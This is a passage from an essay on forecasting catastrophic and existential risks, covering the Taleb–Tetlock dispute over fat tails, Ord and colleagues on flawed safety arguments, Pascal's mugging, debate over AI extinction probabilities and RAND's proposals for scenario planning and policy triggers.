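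The argument turned hostile during the Covid-19 pandemic. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, called superforecasting a "masquerade". Pandemic deaths have a fat tail, so a few enormous events can account for most of the total, and the average of past pandemics is a bad guide to the next. Taleb and his colleagues want "evidence of no harm" before people take a risk that threatens survival and can spread through a whole system. They accept that some warnings are frivolous, and limit this demand to systemic risks with fat tails.

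In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that they had never tried to measure the size of disasters. Their tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would resolve soon and had a 10% to 90% chance of a Yes. They also used hypothetical curves, roughly matched to tournament results, to show how many false alarms a forecaster has to accept to catch a given share of real threats.

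| Real threats caught | Non-threats flagged by superforecasters | Non-threats flagged by ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Tetlock and his co-authors want fewer false alarms in every row, while Taleb wants society to choose the bottom row when a whole system is at risk. These aims are compatible, as Tetlock and his co-authors say. But by their own figures, skill helps much less in the bottom row, where superforecasters still flag 90% of the non-threats.

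Tetlock and his co-authors' better argument is that Taleb needs probabilities too. Unless he can say which warnings are frivolous, anyone with a frightening story could block genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator, and to say which are frivolous he has to judge how probable the stories are, even if he never states a number. Tetlock and his co-authors concede that forecasting skill may fall towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly. Later evidence on the limits of expertise is mixed. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) found that experts on nuclear proliferation beat non-experts at every rate of false alarms, but experts on border changes didn't.

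Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered with a formula. If X is the size of the loss and K is some threshold, then:

expected loss from events above K = K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with x running from K to infinity

The first term counts every event above the threshold as if it were exactly at the threshold, and the second term adds the excess. If there is a 1% chance that a pandemic will kill more than a million people, the first term is 10,000 deaths, but the total also depends on how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises.

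| Chance of more than x deaths falls in proportion to | Expected deaths, with a limit of 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 1/x³ | 15,000 |
| 1/x | 100,000 |
| 1/√x | 1.8 million |

If a tournament's questions were only about a million deaths, a forecaster would get the same score in all three cases. Taleb and his co-authors think the tail for pandemics is fatter than the one in the middle row.

This is a serious objection to relying on one yes-or-no question, but a less serious one to forecasting in general, because the formula consists entirely of probabilities. Forecasters could estimate them by answering the same question for a million, ten million and a hundred million deaths, though nobody has tested their skill at the highest thresholds.

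The two sides also disagree about what the 2013 paper said. Tetlock and his co-authors say it recognised that the two approaches were complementary, while Taleb and his colleagues say it meant the exact opposite. Its abstract mostly warns against confusing binaries with real exposures, which is closer to Taleb's reading.

Taleb and his co-authors question whether better probability estimates are useful, asking what anyone would do differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea were 17% instead of 15%. Tetlock and his co-authors defend the value of such estimates, asking what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 if the chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. By the cost-loss rule, a revised probability changes the decision only for precautions whose threshold lies between the old figure and the new one. There are probably few such precautions between 15%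 and 17%, and many between 1% and 10%.

Human extinction is closer to a yes-or-no event than a war or a pandemic is, because everyone dies if it happens. Taleb's objection therefore has less force against forecasts of extinction than against forecasts of an "AI catastrophe", which might kill a tenth of humanity or nearly all of it. For extinction, the main difficulty is estimating the probability, p.

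### When the argument might be wrong

Experts sometimes calculate that a disaster has a one in a billion chance. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of disaster if the experts' argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report gives a disaster a one in a billion chance, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster if it is. The chance that the argument is sound and the disaster happens is about one in a billion, while the chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is one in a million. The disaster is therefore about a thousand times more likely than the report's figure, and nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that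 the argument is flawed.

It is not pessimistic to put the chance of a serious flaw in an argument at 1 in 1,000. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Experts have also made large mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

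A safety study for a particle accelerator in New York State put the chance of its destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The study relied on about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. Five years after the accelerator started running, two researchers noticed a flaw. The study had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, the researchers put the risk even lower, at under one in a trillion per year.

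Ord and his co-authors applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider shortly before it started. If people were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, and there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to be sure it was that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses their argument to advise courts, and concludes that the upper limit on the collider's risk is mostly the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. The true risk could be far below that limit, because a flawed assessment doesn't make the collider dangerous.

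P(X | not A) is the least certain number in the formula. If the disaster in the first example had only a one in a million chance given a flaw, the total would be two in a billion, just twice the reported figure. Doubt about an argument matters most when we have some other reason to think the disaster is possible. Experts can reduce that doubt by giving several independent arguments, as physicists did when they assessed whether the collider could make dangerous black holes.

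An error could also have made the estimate too high, but Ord and colleagues argue that an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise. The reverse is true of estimates near 100%. Suppose a sceptic argues that AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction, but is only 95% sure of the argument and would say 2% if it were wrong. Her overall probability should be about 0.1%, a hundred times her first figure. Someone whose argument implies a 99% chance of extinction, but who is 80% sure of it and would say 10% if it were wrong, should lower the estimate to about 81%.

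### Pascal's mugging

The cost-loss rule can go badly wrong when L is enormous. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2007, a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill a vast number of people if you refuse. No matter how small a probability you give his story, he can name enough victims to push C/L below it, and the rule then favors paying him. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes it sensible to believe in God, however unlikely his existence is.

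One reply is that the stranger can name any number he likes, so a larger number isn't evidence that he can kill more people. If the probability you give his threat falls at least as fast as his number grows, pL never gets larger. Ord and his co-authors faced a similar problem, because no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

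Price accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable worry in general, but says it isn't relevant to AI because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. He is right about the total risk, since even 0.12% is far greater than the chance that the stranger has magical powers. But the rule depends on how much a particular precaution lowers the risk, and that can be tiny. With 8 billion people alive, a $1 billion programme that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, at $125,000 each, which is cheap compared with many safety regulations.

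Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in risk, and the programme might raise the risk, for example if its research helped companies build dangerous systems sooner. Before counting the 8,000 lives, its supporters should be able to explain how it would work and why it is more likely to help than to harm. Supporters of a vaccine stockpile can do this easily, but many AI proposals don't yet come with such an explanation.

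### Are the probabilities too unreliable?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't use estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Extinction from AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, so they think the published figures are guesses that look like measurements. Scoring rules can't show whether estimates are accurate for an event that happens at most once. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that waiting for concrete evidence of an existential risk may mean waiting too long, but point out that governments have to set priorities and give little attention to some conceivable risks, such as alien invasion.

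Some evidence suggests that forecasts of very unlikely events are unreliable. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, changing the question's format changed the estimated risk of extinction by a factor of about a million. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events, so the figures from its forecasting tournament may be too high or too low. He also understands why a policymaker would rather rely on an analyst who can explain the causes of a risk than on a number from strangers recruited online.

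He defends publishing the numbers on the grounds that people who debate AI policy already assume the risk is or isn't large enough to matter, but rarely say how large they think it is. Stating a probability at least shows where they disagree. The comparison with aliens supports him, since a government that ignores alien invasions has judged them very unlikely.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works at Metaculus, also defends using probabilities for rare and unique events. Hickman argues that they let people see who is consistently right about AI progress, and that they complement scenario planning. As the tournaments showed, though, a good record of predicting next year's capabilities is little evidence that a forecaster is right about extinction.

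How much this unreliability matters depends on the policy. If any risk above 0.01% would justify a precaution, a government only needs to know that the risk is higher than that, and both groups in the institute's study think it is. A policy that is justified only by a risk above 5% is worthwhile if the worried group is right, but wasteful if the sceptics are. No available evidence can settle which group is right, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is convincing for such policies. They favour policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and think tight restrictions on AI could increase the risk. One of their readers replied that if the risk is so uncertain, they can't be confident about that either.

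### Scenarios and triggers

RAND's 2026 review recommends using forecasts without requiring an exact probability. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with a war over Taiwan, which American defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. Planners would use forecasts to pick out scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, and then work out a response to each. The review also recommends more conditional forecasts, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance.

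Sarma and colleagues take the harms of overpreparing seriously. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research whose loss nobody will notice. They warn that arguing from the greater harm of underpreparing can justify almost any spending on safety if taken far enough, as in Pascal's mugging. They therefore prioritise investments that are useful on any timeline, such as technical experts in government and the ability to test AI systems.

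For more expensive measures, the review suggests deciding in advance what evidence would make officials reconsider. Its examples are AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The relevant evidence would also differ by policy. A dangerous capability should prompt security measures as soon as a model has it, even if the model isn't on sale, while help for workers can mostly follow measured effects on jobs and wages.

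The review advises against making these triggers automatic. AI systems have already passed professional exams and scored almost perfectly on tests designed to stay difficult for years, and no single result changed policy much. It is hard to choose a threshold in advance that will still seem important when a system crosses it. Automatic triggers would keep officials from explaining away each crossing, but a badly chosen trigger could force an expensive response to a meaningless test score.

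Someone also has to measure whether AI has reached a trigger, and the companies hold the best data on automated research. METR's November assessment covered the speed of Anthropic's progress, not the share of research that AI does. A company may also have a reason to prefer a low reading, as Anthropic did. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to track automation in a standard format that they could later share with regulators.

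A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to legislate and administer, so the review recommends building them before job losses appear. It also says that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations it describes won't be ready in time. If a measure takes three years to set up and the trigger gives one year's warning, officials have to decide whether to start while the probability is still small.
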